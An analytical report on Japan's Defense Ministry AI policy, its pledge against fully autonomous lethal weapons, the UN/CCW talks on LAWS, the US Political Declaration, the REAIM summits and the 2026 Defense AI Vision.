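# Japan's Defense Ministry AI policy and its position on autonomous weapons

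## Japan's pledge not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons

### Background

The Ministry of Defense runs Japan's armed forces, which are called the Self-Defense Forces (SDF). Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war and bars the country from keeping "war potential". Successive governments have interpreted this as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defense, and the SDF and their weapons must stay within that limit. The SDF are short of recruits, so the ministry has a practical interest in machines that need fewer people.

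An autonomous weapon usually means one that selects and attacks a target by itself once a person has activated it. A drone that circles over an area and dives at anything its software classes as a radar is autonomous in this sense, while a missile that a pilot aims at a particular ship is not. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but have never agreed on a binding definition.

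States discuss LAWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its detailed rules are in protocols, each covering one type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which began work in 2017. Both the group and the meetings of the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons in any case. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

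### How the pledge took shape

Members of Japan's parliament, the Diet, have debated LAWS since 2015, according to the scholar Daisuke Akimoto. The earliest version of the pledge that Japan itself cites dates from April 2016, when its delegation told an informal CCW meeting that the government had "no plan to develop robots with humans out of the loop", which might be capable of killing indiscriminately. Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), a paper for the GGE dated 22 March 2019, includes that statement in a footnote. Its main text says that Japan has "no plan to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" and has said so repeatedly at CCW meetings. On 25 March, Japan's ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, told the GGE that Japan had not developed such weapons either, according to the news report *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns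 fully automated arms* (2019).

In 2019 the scope of Japan's pledge depended on "meaningful human control", which Japan explained as proper operation by people who have enough information about the weapon. It admitted that states disagreed about how much control was necessary and at which stage of a weapon's life. Japan wanted international rules to cover only weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous and without such control. On lethality, it suggested starting with systems designed to kill people directly, because a wider scope would tempt states to evade the rules for their own security.

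In a part of the same paper that gets less attention, Japan said it intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons with meaningful human control, since these would save labor and manpower. It also wanted no restriction on the highly automated weapons already in service. From early on, then, the pledge set a limit on a program that Japan meant to pursue.

### The working paper of May 2024

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Japan's reply of 24 May 2024 (Japan, 2024) is the fullest account of its position and gives the pledge its present wording: Japan has no intention of developing "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement". This wording replaces "meaningful human control" with "human involvement". Japan noted that delegations use control,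 judgment and supervision in several senses each, and that what counts as "meaningful" may vary with the weapon and with future technology. This is a fair description of the talks, but "involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and the change makes the pledge harder to apply.

The pledge covers developing such a weapon, but not buying one abroad or using one. Elsewhere in the paper, Japan wrote that both the development and the use of these weapons "must not be permitted internationally". Buying one would contradict that position without breaking the pledge as worded. Japan also promised not to research, develop or operate any weapon whose use domestic or international law forbids, though this adds little to its existing duties.

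The phrase about what states must not permit covers two kinds of weapon. The first is weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because they are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The description of the second repeats the words of the pledge and adds that these systems "do not involve an appropriate level of human judgment" and that nobody can operate them within a responsible chain of human command and control. It is unclear whether the addition explains "completely without human involvement" or narrows it further.

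Japan conceded that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement, but argued that the law still requires it because the law binds the parties to a conflict and only humans can answer for a breach. If a weapon operates without human involvement, it may be hard to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result, and the weapon may harm civilians by behaving in ways its users did not intend. Japan therefore held that human responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that commanders must know enough about a weapon to exercise judgment over it.

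It also gave the reason that fully autonomous lethal weapons may not be able to ensure compliance with the law, "at least in the present moment". Better technology could remove that objection, though presumably not the one about responsibility.

The paper was openly favorable to autonomous weapons under human judgment. Japan considered it a significant security benefit that they can reduce human error, improve compliance with the law and save manpower. The paper proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, as well as mechanisms for weapons to destroy or deactivate themselves. For details, it referred to draft articles that Japan had submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

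Japan wanted "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It had in mind codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations. States would develop these by consensus, with the technologically advanced powers taking part. Japan had used softer language in 2019, when it called rules on lethal weapons without meaningful human control "intrinsically desirable" and said only that a binding instrument would be difficult to formulate immediately.

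The pledge is a statement of intent, and the paper provides no way to check it. Its practical weight inside Japan comes from later documents. Under its 2025 guideline, the ministry uses the pledge as a test for research projects, and the Defense AI Vision of November 2026 restates it.

### A munition that selects its own target

An example makes the pledge's wording easier to judge. Suppose an operator chooses an area where enemy armor is moving, a time and a type of target, then launches a munition. The munition searches the area, selects one vehicle and strikes it without anyone having seen or approved that vehicle beforehand.

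Under the ordinary meaning of its words, the pledge does not cover this weapon, because a human launched it and so it did not operate *completely* without human involvement. But on this reading, the pledge excludes almost no weapon that an army would want. Someone switches on every weapon, and Japan wrote that human involvement should be considered across a weapon's whole life cycle, which could include the engineers who set its target profile.

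A stricter reading uses the phrases about judgment and command as the test. It requires that the commander understood how the munition recognizes a vehicle and that the limits on area and time kept its effects predictable. A careless launch or an unpredictable munition would fail this test, but a well-tested munition used in a well-defined area would probably pass. The working paper also suggests this, because its proposed limits on target type, duration and area only make sense for weapons of roughly this sort.

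The Japanese text might support an even stricter reading. *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), a January summary by Japan's disarmament delegation (軍縮会議日本政府代表部), refers to fully autonomous lethal systems that human involvement "does not reach". One could argue that human involvement no longer reaches a munition in flight that nobody can recall. The delegation does not go that far, and it later praises autonomous weapons in which human involvement is assured.

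The GGE set a different boundary for LAWS. Its report of 4 September 2026, as summarized in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes them as weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and attack a target, possibly with deadly effect, without intervention by the operator. The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and the timing. An automatic UN transcript of the group's last session records the understanding that a specific group of targets is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the system still counts as LAWS.

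The munition in the example is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under the GGE's description. It would not be one if the crew had identified a particular tank column and sent the munition against it at a time they chose. The GGE on LAWS (2025) had already noted in its December 2025 draft that a system can still fit the description when an operator sets its target parameters. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal commentary published at West Point, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of such weapons.

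American usage widens the gap. The US Defense Department defines LAWS as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists "full autonomy" and "human out of the loop" as synonyms for this. Japan's 2016 pledge referred to "humans out of the loop" and its 2019 pledge to "fully autonomous" weapons. In the American sense, both phrases would cover the munition. Nothing shows that Japan meant them in that sense, and in 2019 it tied full autonomy to the absence of meaningful human control. Still, the 2024 wording most clearly excludes the munition.

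Japan's working paper opens by describing the weapons under discussion in almost the same terms as the United States does, but the pledge covers only some of them. Press coverage missed this distinction. Jiji Press' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reported that the government had no intention of developing LAWS at all. Japan could develop the munition without breaking its pledge, even though the munition would be a lethal autonomous weapon by the GGE's description.

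That would not make the weapon unlawful. The GGE report calls for LAWS to have a responsible chain of human command, suitable limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Japan had asked for much the same measures in 2024.

### Statements and votes, 2023 to 2026

Japan voted for the General Assembly's December 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Austria proposed the resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. According to the Japanese delegation's summary, the whole G7 voted in favor. The resolution requested a report and did not commit states to a treaty, so voting for it required little of Japan. The Assembly adopted further resolutions on LAWS by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025.

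Japan kept to the same few points in the CCW itself. The parties cut their November 2025 meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Japan put its views in writing. Its *Working paper* (2025) describes an "extremely severe security environment" in which the balance between security and humanitarian concerns matters more. It asks for effective rules under the CCW but does not mention the pledge.

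It also does not appear in the speech that Ambassador Tomiko Ichikawa gave on 7 September 2026, three days after the GGE adopted its report. In *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko* (2026), she praised the report as a "remarkable outcome". She wanted the group to keep working within the CCW toward norms "both universal and effective", but did not mention their legal form. At the same meeting, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

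On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft calling on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations on an instrument. 日本時事新聞 names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, and reports that China abstained. Japan therefore did not vote against the draft, unlike its ally, the United States, but the article does not report whether Japan voted in favor.

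The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, with rival proposals before it. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, with a draft ready for the parties' meeting in 2027.

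The conference adopted neither plan. It told the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature" and to report in 2028, with a recommendation on whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision does not use the word "negotiate", but it goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group was to formulate only the elements of an instrument. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the modest result to Russian opposition.

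Japan attended the conference, but its role in the negotiations is unknown. Three days after the conference closed, 日本時事新聞 could find no record in the published documents of Japan making a statement there. The outcome does match what Ichikawa asked for in September.

### The dispute over a treaty

Some of the pressure for a treaty comes from inside Japan. Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the worldwide association of a Buddhist organization founded there, wants a complete ban on systems that select and attack people. SGI (2026) argued that such weapons reduce the people under attack to data, and that half-automated attacks involving civilians would remove the restraint of human conscience on which international law has relied. It also warned that profiling software could single out members of particular groups based on arbitrary assumptions. Greater accuracy would not answer SGI's objection,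 which is to a machine choosing whom to attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross bases a similar demand on the law of war. For the GGE's final session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under this proposal, a munition that hunts armored vehicles could remain lawful, subject to limits, but the same munition programmed to look for soldiers would be illegal even if a diligent commander launched it. Japan's pledge makes no such distinction, although Japan suggested in 2019 that rules begin with weapons designed to kill people directly.

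The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text and that the group's mandate was about to expire. By 4 September its research arm, Automated Decision Research, had counted 76 such states, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority of its membership. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which reports this count, puts general support for a binding instrument at 130 states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the Review Conference, according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Under the consensus rule, these majorities could not decide the matter.

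In *Statement by Mr. UMETSU Shigeru* (2024), Japan's deputy representative in Geneva called consensus within the CCW "the best way to ensure the effectiveness of the rules" because the major stakeholders belong to it. 日本時事新聞 wrote that if the United States, Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a protocol, it would bind Japan and the others who joined but would not cover the weapons of Japan's neighbors.

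The risk that some states would stay outside a binding treaty is a serious worry for a country in Japan's position, but it is a weaker argument against legal force than it seems. A non-binding text obliges no state at all. Adopting a protocol by consensus does not guarantee membership either, since each state still chooses whether to join. The United States makes a better case for a voluntary text, arguing that the large military powers might accept it sooner and revise it as technology changes. That case depends on states following the text without being obliged to, and Japan's proposals on this point have become weaker. In 2019 it suggested requiring states to report each year on how they review new weapons for legality, whereas its 2024 paper suggests sharing guidelines and good practices.

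Japan's own record also counts against the argument. Japan has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, accepting rules that bind only their members, although the United States, Russia and China have not joined. In 2025 it presided over the mine ban treaty's annual meeting. Japan may see autonomous weapons differently because it expects to need them, given its shortage of personnel, but it does not make the comparison in its papers on LAWS.

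The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. Because the group works by consensus, Japan alone could block a recommendation for a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 has urged the government to tell the public before the meeting whether it still holds its 2024 position.

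## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The talks on LAWS leave out most military uses of AI. A program that schedules supply convoys is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is one that recommends targets to a staff officer, because the officer still decides. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began the same year, cover these uses as well as weapons. Japan supports both, but neither is legally binding.

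### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The United States presented a first version at the REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and issued the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that November. At an event for the Declaration on 13 November, Ambassador Ishikane Kimihiro said that Japan "fully endorses" it and would help to implement it (*Statement by H.E. Mr. ISHIKANE Kimihiro, Permanent Representative of Japan*, 2023). The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined, but not China. The number reached 54 by March 2024 and 58 by December 2024. Washington does not appear to have published a later count.

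The Declaration applies to all "military AI capabilities". According to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), this term includes intelligence analysis, recruitment, accounting, payroll and decision support, which is software that gives commanders information or recommendations. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration.

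The Declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take, and the endorsing states promise that they "will" implement them. The first is that their armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice. The other nine concern law, oversight, the people who handle the systems, and engineering.

Under the declaration, states should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their use of AI meets their legal obligations, and should consider how AI could help them protect civilians. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" applications, including weapons. Steene and Jenks cite as an example a Pentagon directive under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

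Personnel should exercise appropriate care at every stage. Those who use a system or approve its use need enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of agreeing with a machine's recommendation without thinking.

The engineering measures are the most detailed. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and states should test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Defense personnel should be able to audit the data, methods and documentation behind each system. States should also minimize unintended bias and build in safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

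The Declaration qualifies the legal steps, the care, the testing and the safeguards with the word "appropriate", and each state decides for itself what is appropriate. Each state also decides how much to disclose, because the Declaration commits it only to "release appropriate information" about implementation. Steene and Jenks write that the audit measure does not call for anyone outside a country's defense establishment to see the audited material.

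None of the Declaration's ten measures prohibits a weapon. The munition discussed in the previous section, which selects its own target, could satisfy all ten if lawyers had reviewed it, a senior official had overseen the program, the crew understood its limits, and engineers had tested it for its intended use and given it suitable safeguards. Japan's pledge rules out one narrow class of weapon, but the Declaration covers many systems that the pledge does not, including the targeting software that an army is likely to use every day.

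The February 2023 version of the declaration had a provision against AI involvement in the use of nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The final measures contain no such provision. Ishikane still welcomed the commitment of the United States, the United Kingdom and France to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and encouraged the other nuclear powers to do the same.

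### The end of American leadership

The Declaration had some organized support for about a year. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the Declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus.

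The United States no longer promotes the Political Declaration. The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's February 2026 analysis, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, and the only limit it sets is "any lawful use". In October 2025 the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, though it had supported the previous one. It objected that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and American forces.

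The United States does not appear to have formally renounced the Declaration, and the other endorsing states' promises do not depend on it doing so. Japan continued to support the Declaration. In April 2025 its foreign ministry said that it expected more states to join, and two months later the Ministry of Defense called the Declaration "an important initiative" in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*. But the United States was no longer organizing the meetings at which states were to compare their progress.

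### The three REAIM summits

Companies, academics and civil society groups attend the REAIM summits alongside governments. Each summit has produced a document for states to endorse.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
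| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No | Yes |

The totals for the first two summits and the American and Chinese positions come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. Japan's foreign ministry declared strong support for the summits' outcomes in April 2025, after the Hague and Seoul summits but before A Coruña. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists countries by name, including Japan.

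The Call to Action was a general appeal to prioritize responsible use. The Blueprint set out 20 actions, but Just Security found that it gave little detail on how to carry them out. China refused to endorse it, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Japan has been urging nuclear powers to make the same commitment.

The organizers meant REAIM's third document, *Pathways to Action* (2026), to deal with implementation, and it is more specific than the earlier two. It recommends that decision support systems "support, not replace" human judgment, with the degree of human involvement depending on the task, the technology, the risks and the operator's fatigue. It also recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, testing requirements in procurement, audit trails and incident reporting. Governments are encouraged to designate an official, such as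 a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work. Outsiders could check some of these steps, for example whether a defense ministry has designated an official. Still, the document only invites states to act. Most of its recommendations use firm verbs such as "ensure" and "conduct", but it recommends only that governments "consider" risk assessments before deploying a system.

Support fell as the text became more concrete. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Reuters in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish list has since grown to 45. Like the United States and China, Israel and Russia did not sign, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are also missing from the list, although all four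 co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that the UN General Assembly adopted two months earlier.

Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign anything. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma in which they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

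The document also omits three of the five main recommendations of the commission that the REAIM process had set up. RSIS lists them as a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The meeting closed without any announcement of a fourth summit.

### Japan's case at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly, which in December 2024 asked states for their views on military AI other than LAWS. Japan was one of 31 states to reply, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. Japan's reply, dated 11 April 2025, is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

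The paper starts from the propositions that existing international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI, that states should use AI responsibly, and that humans remain accountable for its effects. According to the paper, AI could improve precision, speed up analysis, reduce human error and save labor, and it might protect civilians better. Japan also cautions that using AI should not be a goal in itself. States should begin with a problem that people have identified and ask whether AI is effective against it. Here the paper repeats the Declaration's measure on well-defined uses almost word for word.

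Japan lists misuse, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, which may arise from bias or unintended consequences. It also wants to prevent AI from helping states or other groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. The Ministry of Defense draws on seven concepts from Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* to reduce the risks, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and a "human-centric" approach. The guidelines were written for companies, and the paper does not explain what fairness or privacy would mean in military uses such as identifying targets.

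Japan's paper also does not explain how much human involvement is enough. It cites the ministry's 2024 basic policy, under which AI supports human decisions and human involvement is "essential". Both an officer who studies the evidence behind a recommended target and one who approves forty recommendations in an hour are involved. The Declaration's measure on automation bias addresses that difference more directly than anything in Japan's paper.

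Japan wants an approach to rules that is "flexible, balanced, and realistic" and does not hamper research. It warns that singling out a particular AI technology as a problem could discourage civilian innovation, because civilian and military technologies are now so hard to tell apart. This is a reasonable argument against restricting a technology itself, but a much weaker one against rules on how armed forces may use it, which the REAIM documents and the Declaration are mostly about. Japan proposes no new instrument. It strongly supports both initiatives and asks for transparency, exchanges of good practice and help for countries with less expertise.

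In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the resolution; Japan neither opposed it nor abstained. The exchanges opened on 15 June 2026, and *Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko Permanent Representative of Japan* (Ichikawa, 2026) mostly restated the earlier paper and repeated some of its sentences. Ichikawa again cited the 2024 basic policy and called human involvement essential.

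The main difference between Ichikawa's speech and the paper is that she did not mention the REAIM summits or the Political Declaration, both of which Japan had promoted by name a year earlier. She did thank the Netherlands and South Korea for their work at the UN. The omission may mean little in a short opening statement, but it fits the state of the two initiatives by then. The UN Secretary-General had recommended steps toward a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Ichikawa called the exchanges timely but did not say whether Japan wanted such a process. In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was going further by launching a new initiative on the subject.

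### Are non-binding commitments worth having?

Governments that endorse these texts face no procedure if they then ignore them. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, support the summits but concede that the outcome documents are not enforceable and typically contain common-sense commitments. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN's 2025 report on military AI includes the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmenting the field and undermining more inclusive talks. RSIS rejects a version of this criticism, noting that the same two countries started REAIM and sponsored the UN resolutions.

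The reply, familiar from the talks on LAWS, is that voluntary texts can attract military powers that would refuse a treaty. The evidence supported this in 2023, when the United States had written the Declaration and both it and China had endorsed the REAIM document. By February 2026 neither would sign the latest REAIM document, although it was still non-binding. Another weakness is that the United States could abandon its work on the Declaration without taking any formal step, whereas states usually have to give notice before leaving a treaty.

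The refusals suggest that the documents have some political significance. China would hardly have rejected the Blueprint over one passage if it thought endorsement had no consequences.

Horowitz and Kahn make a case for continuing that depends less on the great powers. Armed forces are already adopting AI, often with haphazard policies or none, and want to know how to use it safely. Middle powers could use REAIM to share what they have learned and take over the training work once done under the Declaration. Japan is well placed to take part, given its interest in good practice and capacity building. The argument seems right but incomplete, because much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States, and Just Security therefore expects a common international standard to be harder to reach without US participation.

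Japan is a fairly good example of a government acting on voluntary commitments at home. The Ministry of Defense reproduces all ten of the Declaration's measures in its 2025 guideline and cites the Declaration as part of the background to writing it. The ministry describes endorsing states as "required" to implement the measures, while acknowledging that the Declaration is not legally binding. It might have written similar rules anyway, since the United States and Britain already had their own and Japan had set out its position on LAWS. The guideline also covers only research and development, whereas the Declaration extends to how armed forces use AI in operations.

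## The ministry's AI policy of 2024 and its 2026 revision

The Ministry of Defense had no general policy on AI until 2 July 2024, when Defense Minister Minoru Kihara announced one together with a strategy for recruiting and training cyber personnel. He called both the first of their kind, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024). The ministry revised the policy on 27 November 2026 and renamed it the Defense AI Vision. Neither version is a law, but both guide what the SDF buy and how they use it.

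### The basic policy of July 2024

In its basic policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), the ministry gave Japan's shrinking population and the changing character of war as its main reasons for using AI. The SDF have to do more with fewer people, while battles move faster and sensors produce more data than staff can sort by hand. The ministry also did not want to fall behind other countries. It noted that the United States was considering AI for command systems that combine data from many sources, and that China was reportedly strengthening its AI-enabled drones.

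The policy deals with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote. The ministry was cautious about what such software could do. AI cannot take in a whole situation and work out what the problem is, which is why people have to identify the problem first. A task is suitable if it has a correct answer, or something close to one, and if enough good data exist to train a system. On that basis the ministry chose seven priority areas:

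- target detection and identification, using radar tracks and satellite and aerial images
- intelligence, including the analysis of social media, radio signals and pictures
- command and control, where AI would improve targeting and propose courses of action to commanders
- logistics, such as forecasting demand for spare parts
- unmanned systems, where AI would control the machines and decide their actions
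- cybersecurity, including the protection of AI systems themselves
- office work

In all of these, AI was to support human judgment. On human involvement, the Japanese wording is only that readers should bear in mind that it is necessary, which is milder than a requirement to ensure it. Like Japan's later UN paper, the policy does not specify how much involvement is enough. The rule that AI should support human judgment also fits poorly with the plans for unmanned systems, because software that decides what a drone does next does more than support a person's judgment, even if a person set the mission.

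The ministry listed error, bias from skewed training data, and misuse among the risks. It also described "domain shift", the loss of accuracy when a system processes data unlike those it was trained on. This is a serious problem for armed forces whose data come mostly from peacetime. A program trained on routine surveillance of passing ships might do much worse once an enemy jams radars and uses decoys. The ministry admitted that AI gives limited answers in unprecedented situations, and suggested holding exercises partly to collect data.

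To reduce the risks, the ministry selected passages from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, including advice to counter automation bias, keep logs and make sure people can control a system. It also promised a separate guideline for weapons research, and this followed in June 2025.

Much of the policy concerns the ministry's late start. It only began building the data infrastructure that AI needs in fiscal 2023. The ground, maritime and air forces had separate information systems, and some work was still on paper. Japan's Digital Agency had criticized the government as a whole for not taking data seriously, and the ministry wrote that it was no exception. Its remedies were a catalog of its data, common formats, a shared cloud, AI courses for personnel and more hiring from the private sector. Yamaguchi (2026), in a paper on Japan's military AI, dates the first efforts to the mid-2010s and finds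 that they gained momentum after the 2024 policy and the 2025 guideline.

### Why the ministry revised it after two years

Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi explained that AI changes quickly and the ministry should not hesitate to revise its policy, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026). Two wars had also changed what the ministry thought it needed.

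The ministry's main lesson from the war in Ukraine was about the use of cheap drones in large numbers. A March 2026 briefing by the ministry, *防衛力の変革の方向性②* (2026), describes how Russia combined mass-produced attack drones and decoys with missiles, and how Ukraine destroyed expensive ships and bombers with cheap drones. Surveillance drones made troop movements near the front visible to both sides.

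The war between Iran and the United States and Israel drew attention to the speed of military decision-making. On 4 September 2026 the ministry published an analysis which concluded that combining many drones with AI had become an established way of fighting. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry noted the American use of AI to select targets and means of attack, and wanted the SDF to keep up with the speed of US decision-making. Japan expects to fight alongside American forces, and a Japanese headquarters that took hours to make a decision its partner makes in minutes would either delay joint operations or have little say in them.

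In April 2026 the ministry's advisory board on science and technology had similarly urged Japan to speed up, writing that the United States had moved to operations that assume the use of AI (防衛科学技術委員会, 2026). The board's report does not represent the ministry's official view.

The shortage of personnel had meanwhile become more pressing. The Ministry of Defense's June briefing *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026) calls a reduction in SDF personnel "unavoidable" in the medium to long term. Koizumi later estimated the reduction at about 40,000 people by 2035 and 90,000 by 2045, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *日本防卫大臣：不能让任何人低估日本* (2026).

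The government is also rewriting the three December 2022 documents that set its defense policy: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. It plans to finish by the end of 2026. *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026), published by 新浪军事 on a Chinese portal, cites a September Kyodo report that AI would be central to the revision and that the draft buildup program proposed buying more than 50,000 unmanned systems. Koizumi told parliament in October that he would revise the AI policy in light of the new documents, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported in *Япония представит новую концепцию применения ИИ в сфере обороны* (2026).

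The Vision appeared before the three documents were finished. In late November the government was still negotiating how much to spend on defense over the five years from fiscal 2027. The ministry had estimated 70 to 80 trillion yen, and the government was trying to reduce this to just under 60 trillion, according to a Kyodo report cited in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (小島, 2026), a column on technology regulation.

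### The Defense AI Vision

Through the Vision, the ministry wants to move from individual uses of AI to changing how Japan's defense forces operate. The fullest published account, 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026), lists three shifts the ministry is aiming for: turning information into decisions and action quickly, having humans command and bear responsibility, and continuing to choose and improve its AI for itself. The Vision also covers technology that the 2024 policy did not discuss, notably AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks across several systems within the authority people give them.

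The Vision has five principles:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and based on law and rules.
3. Systems are safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry can use the technology and data it needs continuously and independently.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves them quickly.

The principle on law requires AI to comply with international humanitarian law and domestic law from research to operations, and repeats Japan's pledge on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Under the principle on safety, the ministry accepts that a system's performance can change after it enters service. It plans to test systems before use, monitor them in operation, reassess them regularly and check each update, with the option to restore an earlier version. This is close to the Political Declaration's measure on testing throughout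 a system's life.

Most of the seven areas of work in the 2026 revision carry over from 2024. Target detection is no longer a separate area, and the analysis of radar tracks and satellite images now comes under information analysis. A new area covers education, training and international activities such as peacekeeping. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry wants to connect the seven areas rather than treat them as separate projects, from the arrival of information to a commander's decision and the movement and supply of units.

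| | 2024 basic policy | Defense AI Vision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Apply AI to problems that people have identified | Change how the SDF operate |
| Human role | AI supports judgment; human involvement must be ensured | Humans set AI's purpose and authority, supervise it, can intervene, and bear ultimate command and responsibility |
| Performance | Collect new data and retrain systems | Also monitor and reassess systems in use, and return to earlier versions if necessary |
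| Suppliers | Draw more on private expertise | Also keep the ability to modify, stop or replace a product |
| Leadership | The chief digital officer acts in practice as chief data officer | The chief digital officer is formally also chief AI officer and chief data officer |
| Measure of success | None set | Effect on missions and work, not the number of systems |

The appointment of a chief AI officer matches a recommendation that Japan had endorsed at the REAIM summit in A Coruña. However, the same official is responsible for expanding the use of AI across the ministry, and the ministry has yet to define the post's powers, so it is unclear whether anyone will be able to stop a popular project on safety grounds.

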